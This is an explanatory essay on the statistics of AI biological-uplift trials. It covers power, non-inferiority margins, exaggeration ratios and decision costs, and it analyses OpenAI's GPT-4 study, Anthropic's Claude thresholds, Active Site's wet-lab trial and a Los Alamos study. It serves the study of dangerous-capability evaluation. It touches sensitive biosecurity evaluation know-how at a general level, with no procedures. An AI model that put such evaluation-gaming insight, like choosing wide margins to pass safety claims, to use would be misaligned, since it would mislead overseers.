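The 56% power figure is calculated using the observed gap as the true effect, so it adds nothing to the p-value as a summary of the data. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that researchers often use such after-the-fact calculations to excuse a non-significant result. The figure is not evidence that the effect exists, because the calculation assumes that it does.

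A study can also have less power than planned, as happened in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial when too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

### Supporting a claim of "at most a small uplift"

To show that an uplift is small, researchers first state the smallest uplift that would matter, which statisticians call the margin. After the study, they check whether the upper confidence limit is below it. For a claim about the upper limit only, the usual choice is a one-sided 95% limit, which the true effect exceeds in 5% of repeated studies. In the running example it is

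0.88 + 1.68 × 0.48 = 1.69 points

This is a little lower than the 1.85 points at the top of the two-sided interval, which divides its 5% error between both ends.

The study has ruled out an uplift that matters if the margin was 2 points, but not if it was 1 point. Another way to check this is to test how often chance would produce a gap of 0.88 points or less if the true uplift equalled the margin. This would happen 1.2% of the time for a margin of 2 points and 40% of the time for a margin of 1 point.

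This is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than the margin. In a study of dangerous capabilities, "worse" means that people with the AI become more capable of doing harm. An equivalence test checks both directions, so it suits a claim that AI makes no real difference to, say, programmers' speed. The usual method is to test against the upper and lower margins separately, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between them. Here that interval runs from 0.07 to 1.69 points, so the result shows equivalence within 2 points but not within 1.

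An effect can be both significantly above zero and significantly below the margin. In the running example, one-sided tests at 0.05 show that GPT-4 helped the experts and that it helped them by less than 2 points. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" would be defensible if the company had defined "mild" beforehand as less than 2 points, but it had set no such limit.

A study designed to show that an uplift is below the margin needs its own sample-size calculation. The answer depends on the distance between the margin and the true uplift:

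| Margin | People per arm if the true uplift is 0 | If it is 0.5 points | If it is 0.88 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37 | 144 | About 2,480 |
| 1.5 points | 17 | 37 | 94 |
| 2 points | 10 | 17 | 30 |

These figures give an 80% chance of success with a one-sided test at 0.05. A wide margin makes the claim easy to establish, so anyone who wants to release a model has a reason to choose one. Researchers therefore need to justify the margin based on risk and record it, with a date, before they collect the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends equivalence tests for claims of no effect or a small one. It also recommends stating in the abstract whether the study tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

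### When researchers have to show that a model is safe

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts most AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety research, which has to provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent. Under an ordinary significance test, the starting assumption is that the AI has no effect, whereas under a non-inferiority test it is that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, so the evaluator has to show that the uplift is smaller.

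A company then gains nothing by running a small study, because having fewer participants raises the upper limit and makes the study less likely to show that the model is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such margins in its template for arguing that one AI system is at least as safe as another.

Anthropic published numerical limits for uplift in its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for a hazardous biological project. Anthropic judged that risk would remain acceptable if the AI group scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a score 5 or more times as high would mean significant additional risk.

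| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to that figure to rule out the need for stricter protections. As Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the company released the model with those protections as "a precautionary and provisional action". A rough calculation with nine people per group supports that decision. It puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the ratio at about 3.5 if the ± figures are standard deviations, and above 6 if they are standard errors. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic concluded did not need the protections, the limit would be about 2.4 in the first case and above 4 in the second. The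 trial alone therefore rules out a ratio of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 only if the ± figures are standard deviations, although Anthropic also had other evidence.

By July 2026 Anthropic had gone further. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, so the company treats the model as having this capability and applies the protections anyway. It may also skip uplift trials for models that are not its most capable. Under this policy a small, noisy trial can no longer wrongly exempt a model from these protections, but some models may have protections they don't need.

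Rare successes are especially hard to rule out. If nobody in an arm of 25 completes a dangerous task, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%, using a one-sided 95% limit. When nobody succeeds, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper limit is 0.57%. That may be low enough for a common, minor harm, but it is too high to rule out a catastrophic one that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

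### Why small studies exaggerate significant effects

Low power also exaggerates the estimates that reach significance. With 25 people per arm and a threshold of 0.001, only gaps above about 1.57 points are significant. If the true uplift is 0.88 points, any significant estimate must be at least about 1.8 times the true value. Significant estimates would average about 1.7 points, nearly double the true uplift. At the ordinary one-sided threshold of 0.05, they would average about 1.2 points, or 1.4 times the true uplift.

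Gelman and Carlin call this average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is about 1.12 in a study with 80% power and a two-sided threshold of 0.05, but it rises quickly once power falls below 50%. Their example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl first, against 48% of the others. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on the sex ratio suggested that a true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant estimates from such a survey would overstate its size by a factor of about 8 on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

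OpenAI published the 0.88-point gap as non-significant, so this filter did not apply to it. The danger is greater for someone reading a collection of small uplift studies that includes only the significant ones.

Using a small study to plan a larger one can also go wrong. Gelman and Carlin advise against taking the effect size from the study's own data, and OpenAI intended to use its results to choose later sample sizes. If the true uplift were 0.5 points, a new study with 47 people per arm would have 41% power instead of the intended 80%. It would need 144 people per arm to reach 80%.

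Gelman and Carlin prefer an effect size based on outside evidence. They criticise planning around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller. That objection is weaker for a safety study, where missing an effect too small to matter does little harm.

In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) disputes how useful these calculations are. A later article by Lakens and colleagues, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, recommends instead reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could be significant. In the running example, this is 0.81 points at the 0.05 threshold and 1.57 points at 0.001. The article also recommends adjusting estimates for selection and testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum that matters. Testing against a minimum of 0.5 points gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.22, so the study can't show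 that the uplift is above 0.5 points. It also can't show that the uplift is below 1 point.

Gelman replied that nearly every study should have a design analysis, such as a power calculation. But he rarely calculates exaggeration ratios in his own work, because he doesn't select results by significance. Both sides agree that such selection inflates estimates. For an uplift study, the critical effect size is easier to report than the exaggeration ratio because it doesn't require guessing the true effect.

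### Which errors matter more

OpenAI considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm. This is plausible, because the harm from a missed danger may be irreversible, while a false alarm may cause some delay or unnecessary restrictions. But if OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.001, its analysis would have missed a true uplift of 0.88 points about 91% of the time.

We also can't use this argument to set a threshold without estimating how much harm false alarms do. Taken to its extreme, the argument would have us flag every model, and people would soon ignore the warning.

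*Principles and Guidelines* exempts direct replications and pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group from its 0.005 threshold for new claims. If there is no better estimate, it suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power in a two-sided test at 0.005 requires about 170 to 300 people per arm. A study with 25 per arm would have only a 4% to 7% chance of detecting it.

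Under the proposal, researchers would also treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and label results "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not. The running example's p-value of 0.037 could then count as suggestive evidence of a risk, which may be enough to justify a precaution. The stricter threshold makes sense for an announcement that AI raises productivity, where a false claim could mislead an industry. For dangerous capabilities, it protects against false alarms, which are less serious than missing a real risk.

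The same standard should arguably apply to claims of safety, since "this model adds less than 2 points" is also a new causal claim. In the running example, a one-sided test of that claim at 0.005 would use an upper limit of about 2.2 points, so the study would no longer rule out an uplift of 2 points.

### The Los Alamos case against formal testing

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reject formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. Their participants, employees with no laboratory experience, attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless materials. Each person had up to two attempts, and an expert gave brief help to those who got stuck.

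| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet | One-sided p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all steps at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished all steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

The p-values are calculated from the published counts. The paper's methods section defines success as detection of the product, which is the outcome in the last row, although the first row looks most impressive. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, quotes the first-attempt figures and calls their direction "suggestive".

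With five people per arm, a result is significant in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level only if the AI arm has at least four more successes than the control arm. If the true success rates were 20% in the control arm and 60% in the AI arm, that would happen only about 14% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues were therefore right not to rely on a test of their results.

Their general argument is less convincing. They write that formal testing doesn't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. But random assignment is designed to handle differences between people. More variation means a study needs more participants, though the number may not be very large. Around 20 per arm would give 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 60%.

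They also argue that uplift studies do not currently inform "go/no-go" decisions that need a single answer, but Anthropic had used an uplift trial in such a decision seven months earlier, when it chose the protections for Claude Opus 4.

The case for close observation is much stronger. While developing the study, the researchers found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Participants in the final study complained that long answers from a later model slowed them down. Comparing success rates would not have revealed either problem, and either could help explain why an AI system fails to produce uplift. Researchers can collect such observations in a study that also has a pre-registered test.

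As a rule of thumb for sample size, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing 1 by the probability that a malicious user would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability were 1%, the rule would give a minimum of 100 people in the AI arm, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. However, the chance that someone gives up is different from the chance that AI helps them succeed. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including a success, and raising that to 95% would take 299 people. A single success would also not show uplift without a control arm for comparison.

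### A decision calculation with stated costs

Researchers can compare these positions by attaching costs to the errors. Suppose a company evaluates 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and add 0.88 points, while the other 90 add nothing. It runs a study like the running example on each model and applies safeguards if the result is significant. Unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit per model, and necessary ones prevent all the harm. The table shows the total cost of errors for three assumptions about the cost of missing a dangerous model:

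| Policy | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never apply safeguards | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One-sided test at 0.001 | 9 | 91 | 911 |
| Two-sided test at 0.005 | 9 | 86 | 854 |
| One-sided test at 0.05 | 9 | 48 | 441 |
| One-sided test at 0.20 | 20 | 34 | 181 |
| Always apply safeguards | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When both errors are equally bad, the three stricter tests perform almost equally well, and barely better than never applying safeguards. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best of these policies is to test at a threshold of 0.20, which is far looser than researchers normally accept. The test at 0.001 then does slightly worse than applying safeguards to every model without running a study. When a miss is 100 times as bad, applying safeguards to every model is by far the best policy, because a study this small misses too many dangerous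 ones.

The results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous and a miss counted as a loss of 10 units, the tests at 0.05 and 0.001 would both lead to a loss of about 9 units. The argument in *Principles and Guidelines* is therefore stronger where real effects are rare and false alarms cause large losses, and OpenAI's argument is stronger where neither is true.

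A company can also consider the size of the gap, not only whether it passed a threshold. Kaur's rule is to release the model if the probability that it is dangerous times the harm from a miss is no more than the probability that it is safe times the harm from a needless delay. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless delay, the company should delay release once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

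In the running example, the observed gap is about 5.3 times as likely if the model adds 0.88 points as if it adds nothing. A starting 10% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 5.3 gives a probability of about 37%. The company should apply safeguards, even though the two-sided test was not significant. But if only models that add 2 points are dangerous, the observed gap is about a third as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. The probability of danger then falls from 10% to about 4%, and the same rule favours release without the extra safeguards.

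## Reading a pre-registered trial with mixed results

Unlike the running example, a real trial gives dozens of results, and readers with different views can each find one that suits them. In the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, LLMs did not help novices complete a set of three core tasks. But the AI arm did better on one of the tasks, and the difference was statistically significant among people who attended regularly. The AI arm also led on 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a statistical model chosen after the fact estimated a 1.42-fold gain. Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others.

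### Design and registration

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before randomisation.

The five tasks were pipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping cells alive), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not the method, and allowed unlimited attempts. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. The tasks used unconnected materials, so nobody carried a single project from start to finish.

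To keep the assessors and analysts blind, two coordinators who knew the arm assignments collected the samples under coded names and mixed them. But the two arms worked in separate spaces, so any other difference between those spaces would look like an effect of AI.

Active Site registered the trial twice. The first registration, made before participants started, fixed the primary outcome and the one-sided test. The second was a detailed analysis plan, registered after the trial had begun but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who was in which arm. Analysts writing a plan at that stage cannot favour the arm that is ahead, because they don't know which one it is, but they may know how many people are succeeding overall, and that can influence their choices.

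### The primary outcome

In the AI arm, 4 of the 77 people (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. The risk ratio, the AI arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues' one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.759, meaning that if LLMs made no difference, chance would put at least four of the nine successes in the AI arm about 76% of the time.

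This result is no evidence that LLMs helped, and only weak evidence that they didn't. With five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 successes for a significant result, which is more than two and a half times the internet arm's success rate.

What the trial rules out depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that LLMs would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so the trial excludes a gain that large. But the same assumption implies a risk ratio of about 2.1, which is well inside the interval for the ratio. Because success was so rare, LLMs could have doubled the success rate while adding only six or seven points.

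### Why the trial had so little power

The planned success rates came from assumptions about each core task, and two of the three were far too optimistic:

| Task | Internet arm, planned | Internet arm, observed | AI arm, planned | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
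| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

In the internet arm, almost exactly as many people as expected succeeded at cell culture, but fewer than a third as many as expected succeeded at each of the other two tasks. Few people could therefore meet an outcome that required success at all three.

Outside experts made similar mistakes. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the AI arm. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

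Hong and colleagues used the internet arm's actual success rate to calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The 36% figure looks too high, because Fisher's exact test is conservative when successes are rare. Calculating the power directly for that test gives about 24%. So if LLMs had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably not have detected it.

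### Cell culture and the people who attended

The cell culture task had enough successes for a more informative comparison. The intention-to-treat analysis, which included everyone randomised, gave a p-value of 0.059. The per-protocol analysis, which included only people who followed the study plan (here, by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions), gave a p-value of 0.025.

| People analysed | Internet arm | AI arm | One-sided p-value |
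|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (80%) | 0.025 |

The AI arm leads by 11 successes in both rows. The p-value falls because the per-protocol analysis leaves out 25 people, 21 of whom had failed at cell culture. With fewer failures in both arms, the same 11-success lead is a larger difference in percentage points.

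This kind of exclusion can create an effect where none exists. Suppose each arm has 100 people, the AI makes no difference, and 60 people in each arm succeed. Everyone in the internet arm keeps attending, but in the AI arm, 20 of the 40 people who are failing get tired of the AI's bad advice and stop coming. Among regular attenders, the success rate is then 60% in the internet arm and 75% in the AI arm. The exclusion has undone the randomisation, because the AI influenced who kept attending.

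The trial shows little sign of this. The analysis excluded 12 people from the internet arm and 13 from the AI arm, including two in each arm who had succeeded at cell culture. The regular attenders in the two arms also had similar backgrounds. But these checks can't show that the people who left one arm were as capable or persistent as those who left the other, and small differences matter. If three more people who failed in the AI arm had attended often enough to be counted, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

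Under the registered definition, people could also qualify for the per-protocol analysis by succeeding at all five tasks, whatever their attendance, which would have selected them on the outcome itself. All 128 people included met the attendance rule, so this made no difference.

The per-protocol result addresses the reasonable question of how much LLMs help people who keep going. Answering it requires assuming that the people remaining in each arm are comparable, while the intention-to-treat analysis relies only on randomisation. Hong and colleagues planned the per-protocol analysis as supporting evidence, and readers should treat the 0.025 that way.

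The paper also reported that the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier (95% interval 1 to 11 days, p = 0.02). This is the difference between the arms in average time without a success over about 53 days, counting the whole period for anyone who never succeeded. It therefore reflects a higher success rate as well as faster work, not just the time saved by people who succeeded. The calculation also assumes that people who dropped out would have done as well as those who stayed, so it has the same weakness as the per-protocol analysis. The six-day difference was the only significant one among six comparisons of this kind.

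### Choices made before unblinding

Hong and colleagues made several choices before unblinding that affect how strong the cell culture result looks. They named a one-sided test in the first registration. They originally planned a z-test, which compares two percentages using a normal approximation, but switched to Fisher's exact test in the second registration because too few people had succeeded for the approximation to be reliable. The table shows the p-values that different tests give from the published counts:

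| Test of the cell culture result | Everyone randomised | Regular attenders |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided z-test | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| One-sided Fisher's exact test, as published | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| Two-sided Fisher's exact test | 0.097 | 0.0504 |

If Hong and colleagues had kept the z-test for cell culture, the result for everyone randomised would have been significant (p = 0.042 instead of 0.059). Their reason for switching tests didn't apply to this task, because 95 people succeeded at it. It is hard to suspect them of switching to get a better result, since the switch removed a significant one. The difference between the two p-values also means little, because both come from the same 153 people.

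The two-sided results are less favourable to AI, with a p-value just above 0.05 even among regular attenders. The researchers had registered the one-sided test in advance, but it could not have detected harm. Harm was a real possibility for cloning, where participants had trouble getting accurate help and the models often suggested the wrong materials.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across the four secondary outcomes, which were success at cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. They argued that each task requires a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125. Neither of the two published cell culture results would meet that threshold, and the z-tests wouldn't either. If LLMs had no effect on any of the four tasks and the tests were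 independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.025 or lower would be almost 10%.

Their argument would be stronger if they had singled out cell culture in advance. Instead, they registered it as one of four and featured it in the abstract because it had the most favourable result. A correction for multiple comparisons guards against this kind of selection.

After the trial had ended but before unblinding, the researchers also lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little material to reach the old one reliably. They set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. The change applied equally to both arms, and the researchers did not know which one it would help. It still matters for the primary outcome, because virus production is one of the three core tasks. Reporting the results under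 both thresholds would let readers see whether the change affected the comparison.

The researchers also made smaller changes. On the second day, when few participants were passing the pipetting task, they added an easier standard that let participants move on. Before anyone had submitted a sample for cloning, they reduced the amount of DNA required. Changes like these are normal in a new kind of experiment. Pre-registration created a record that makes them visible, and blinding made it difficult to use them to favour one arm.

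### A lead on 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The completion rate was higher in the AI arm for every step except the last one in cloning. Active Site's public summary gives the count as 16 of 17. If the steps were independent and LLMs made no difference, the AI arm would lead on at least 21 of 22 steps about once in 180,000 trials.

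But the steps are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. The tasks are also connected, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. If each task counted as one independent coin toss, the AI arm would have a 1 in 16 chance of leading on all four, and correlation between the tasks would make that more likely.

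Some steps are also weak measures of ability. The first step of each task is the participant's own report of having started it, and participants knew which arm they were in. For virus production, the researchers used a cut-off of 5% on one intermediate measurement instead of the registered 25%. Ten people in each arm reached the registered milestone, so the AI arm had no lead there.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a problem with another step, requesting the correct materials for cloning. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having done this, but many of them had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 33 had used the correct materials in their last attempt. Whether the AI arm still leads on this step depends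 on the results of the same check for the internet arm.

A better analysis uses each person's furthest step once instead of counting every step as a separate win. Hong and colleagues did this with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to estimate how probable different effect sizes are. The probability that LLMs helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is moderate evidence of better progress, and much less dramatic than 21 out of 22. Results on the four milestones that the researchers had registered in advance were similar. The AI arm was ahead on three, but no difference was significant.

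### The pooled estimate of 1.42

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers fitted another Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that LLMs would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The primary outcome's interval has the same upper limit only by coincidence.

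Pooling across tasks makes sense when each task has too few successes to give a clear answer on its own. Like the multilevel models that Greenland and Hofman prefer, the trial's model pulls each task's estimate towards the average, on the assumption that the effect on one task is evidence about the effect on another. However, 217 of the trial's 279 successes came from pipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. The estimate for a typical task therefore depends heavily on tasks that most people could do without AI.

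The assumption behind pooling may not hold here, because participants could get useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often gave them wrong answers for cloning. If LLMs help with one task and hinder the other, an average describes neither effect, and a person who needs to complete both tasks may be no better off. When Hong and colleagues tested their statistical models on held-out data, the chosen model scored −309.0 and the version that did not pool across tasks scored −310.8. These scores are almost the same, so the data can't settle whether pooling was appropriate.

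The tasks don't provide independent evidence either. The AI arm's success rate at virus production was 1.54 times the internet arm's, but 1.25 times as many people in the AI arm had first completed cell culture. Among people who completed cell culture, the ratio for virus production was only about 1.23. So about half of the lead in virus production, measured as a ratio, is the cell culture lead counted again.

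For the three core tasks combined, the pooled model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the model also uses other results. Active Site's public summary reports the success rates of 5% and 7%, then gives a best estimate of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift without explaining that this range comes from this later model. A reader would naturally take it as the interval for the primary outcome, but that interval extends down to 0.24.

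*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia, wrongly presents the 1.42 as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", when it is an estimate of success at whole tasks.

### What readers concluded

Hong and colleagues concluded that LLMs from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" the number of novices who finished complex laboratory work, although there were signs of a modest benefit. The first claim is reasonable if "substantially" means the gain of more than 20 points that they had planned for, but not if it means a doubling. They acknowledged that low success rates limited what the primary outcome could show. However, they wrote in the discussion that LLM access "did improve" performance in cell culture. "May have improved" would be more accurate, because the p-value for everyone randomised was 0.059, without correction for multiple comparisons.

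Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a METR article that, in Righetti's personal view, the trial suggests the risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, on which models were already beating virologists. The trial counts against the experts' forecasts, the median of which implied a gain of 15 points. But Righetti also warned that such trials may underestimate real-world risk, because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. In this trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. Righetti therefore argued against using these trials as the only basis for judging risk.

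The forecasters were similarly cautious. When Parry and colleagues showed them the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The reason LLMs didn't help more is more disputed. *From Protocol to Pipette* contrasts the trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study that found large gains, and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. But physical work was only one of the differences between the two studies. One cohort in the computer-based study had only 10 people, who worked on written questions over two months.

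Rodriguez and colleagues question how much of the trial's result was due to a lack of hands-on skill. By their count, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials for cloning. In their final attempt, 27 used the wrong materials and another 4 used the wrong method, so about half could not have succeeded whatever their laboratory skill. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. People who worked out the right approach may also have been better in the laboratory, so the whole arm might not have matched that rate with better advice. Still, the figures suggest that wrong answers from the models were part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

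### Trials since February 2026

No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The later study by Gupta and colleagues used a newer model and more people, but covered four subject areas instead of repeating these laboratory tasks. The nonprofit's director is currently working on laboratory trials of AI, according to a mentor profile on MATS's *Active Site* page. Righetti proposed in the METR article that researchers run such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was under way.

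A repeat of the same size would have the same problem unless newer models help much more. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a success rate of only 7% for the AI arm in a 2026 repeat. If the internet arm's rate stays at 6.6%, detecting an odds ratio of 2 with 80% power would take more than 300 people per arm, about four times as many as in the first trial. A cheaper option would be to register each person's furthest step as the primary outcome, with scoring rules for every step fixed in advance, and keep completion of all three core tasks as a secondary outcome.

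## Reporting the size of an effect

Readers usually see a trial's result as a single number or phrase, and accurate descriptions of the same result can sound very different. Marcus wrote that experts were "four times more likely to succeed" with GPT-4 on one task. On that task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 who had only the internet. Someone who wanted to reassure people could have written, just as accurately, that GPT-4 cut the number of failures by an eighth.

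### One result in several forms

| Form | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 16% with GPT-4, 4% without | |
| Difference | 12 percentage points | −6 to 31 points |
| Ratio of successes | 4 | 0.5 to 33 |
| Ratio of failures | 0.875 | 0.72 to 1.06 |
| Odds ratio | 4.6 | 0.5 to 44 |
| One-sided p-value (Fisher's exact test) | 0.17 | |

The difference shows how many more people succeed. If the estimate is right, giving GPT-4 to 100 experts would lead to 12 more successes, or about one for every eight experts. But the difference doesn't show that success was rare without GPT-4, because a rise from 60% to 72% is also 12 percentage points.

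The ratio shows how much GPT-4 multiplied the success rate, but not how low that rate was. It is also very unstable here because it divides by a single success. With no successes in the control arm, the ratio would be infinite, while the difference would rise only from 12 points to 16. The one-sided p-value would then be 0.055, so the result would still not be significant at the 5% level.

The interval for the ratio shows the same problem. Analysts usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where the variance is

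(1/4 − 1/25) + (1/1 − 1/25) = 1.17

The first bracket comes from the AI arm and the second from the control arm, so the one control success accounts for about 80% of the variance. The standard error is √1.17 = 1.08. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 4 and converting back gives a range from 0.5 to 33, which is compatible with GPT-4 having halved the success rate or multiplied it by 33.

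The odds ratio compares successes per failure, which is 4/21 in the AI arm and 1/24 in the control arm. Unlike the ordinary ratio, it gives an equivalent answer whether the analyst counts successes or failures (4.6 or 1/4.6). Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, also produces odds ratios. However, people read an odds ratio of 4.6 as "4.6 times as likely", which is roughly right only when success is rare in both arms.

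The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. With the same success rates in a study ten times as large, the p-value would have been far below 0.001, and the interval for the ratio would have run from 2.0 to 7.8.

The counts are the most useful thing to publish. A reader can calculate everything in the table from the counts, 4 of 25 against 1 of 25, but cannot calculate the other figures from the ratio of 4 alone.

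For average scores, the equivalent is the average, standard deviation and number of people in each arm. Percentage gains in scores can mislead because they depend on where the scale starts. If the control arm averaged 5 on OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, a gain of 0.88 points would be an 18% improvement. If the scale were renumbered from 0 to 9, the control average would be 4 and the same gain would be a 22% improvement.

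### Choosing between a ratio and a difference

The same ratio can describe a negligible change or an enormous one:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Odds ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 4% | 16% | 4 | 4.6 | 120 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 16 | 600 |

Expected harm depends on the last column multiplied by the number of people who try and the damage each success does, which is a reason to report differences. But the success rate in an experiment can differ from the rate in the world, and a difference measured at one starting rate may not apply at another.

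Suppose 0.1% of real attempts at something dangerous succeed without AI. AI raises this to 0.4% if the ratio of 4 from the experiment carries over, or to 12.1% if the difference of 12 percentage points does. The two forecasts use the same experimental result but differ by a factor of about 30. The ratio gives the more believable forecast here, but a single experiment can't show that it will hold in a different setting.

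A safety report therefore needs both, along with the rates in each arm. It should also define success. In Marcus's ratio, success means a high score for a written answer, not a working laboratory procedure.

### How the press reported the GPT-4 study

OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", was about the accuracy of written answers, but news outlets turned it into a statement about risk. Bloomberg, as quoted by Marcus, reported that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) called the result "good news, sort of" and quoted Gizmodo's sarcastic summary that OpenAI wanted to ease concerns because its models "barely help at all".

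The headline of The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* added that the company "says it probably won't happen". OpenAI had made no such forecast, and had written that future systems could possibly provide "sizable benefits to malicious actors". But the article itself said that the finding was not conclusive.

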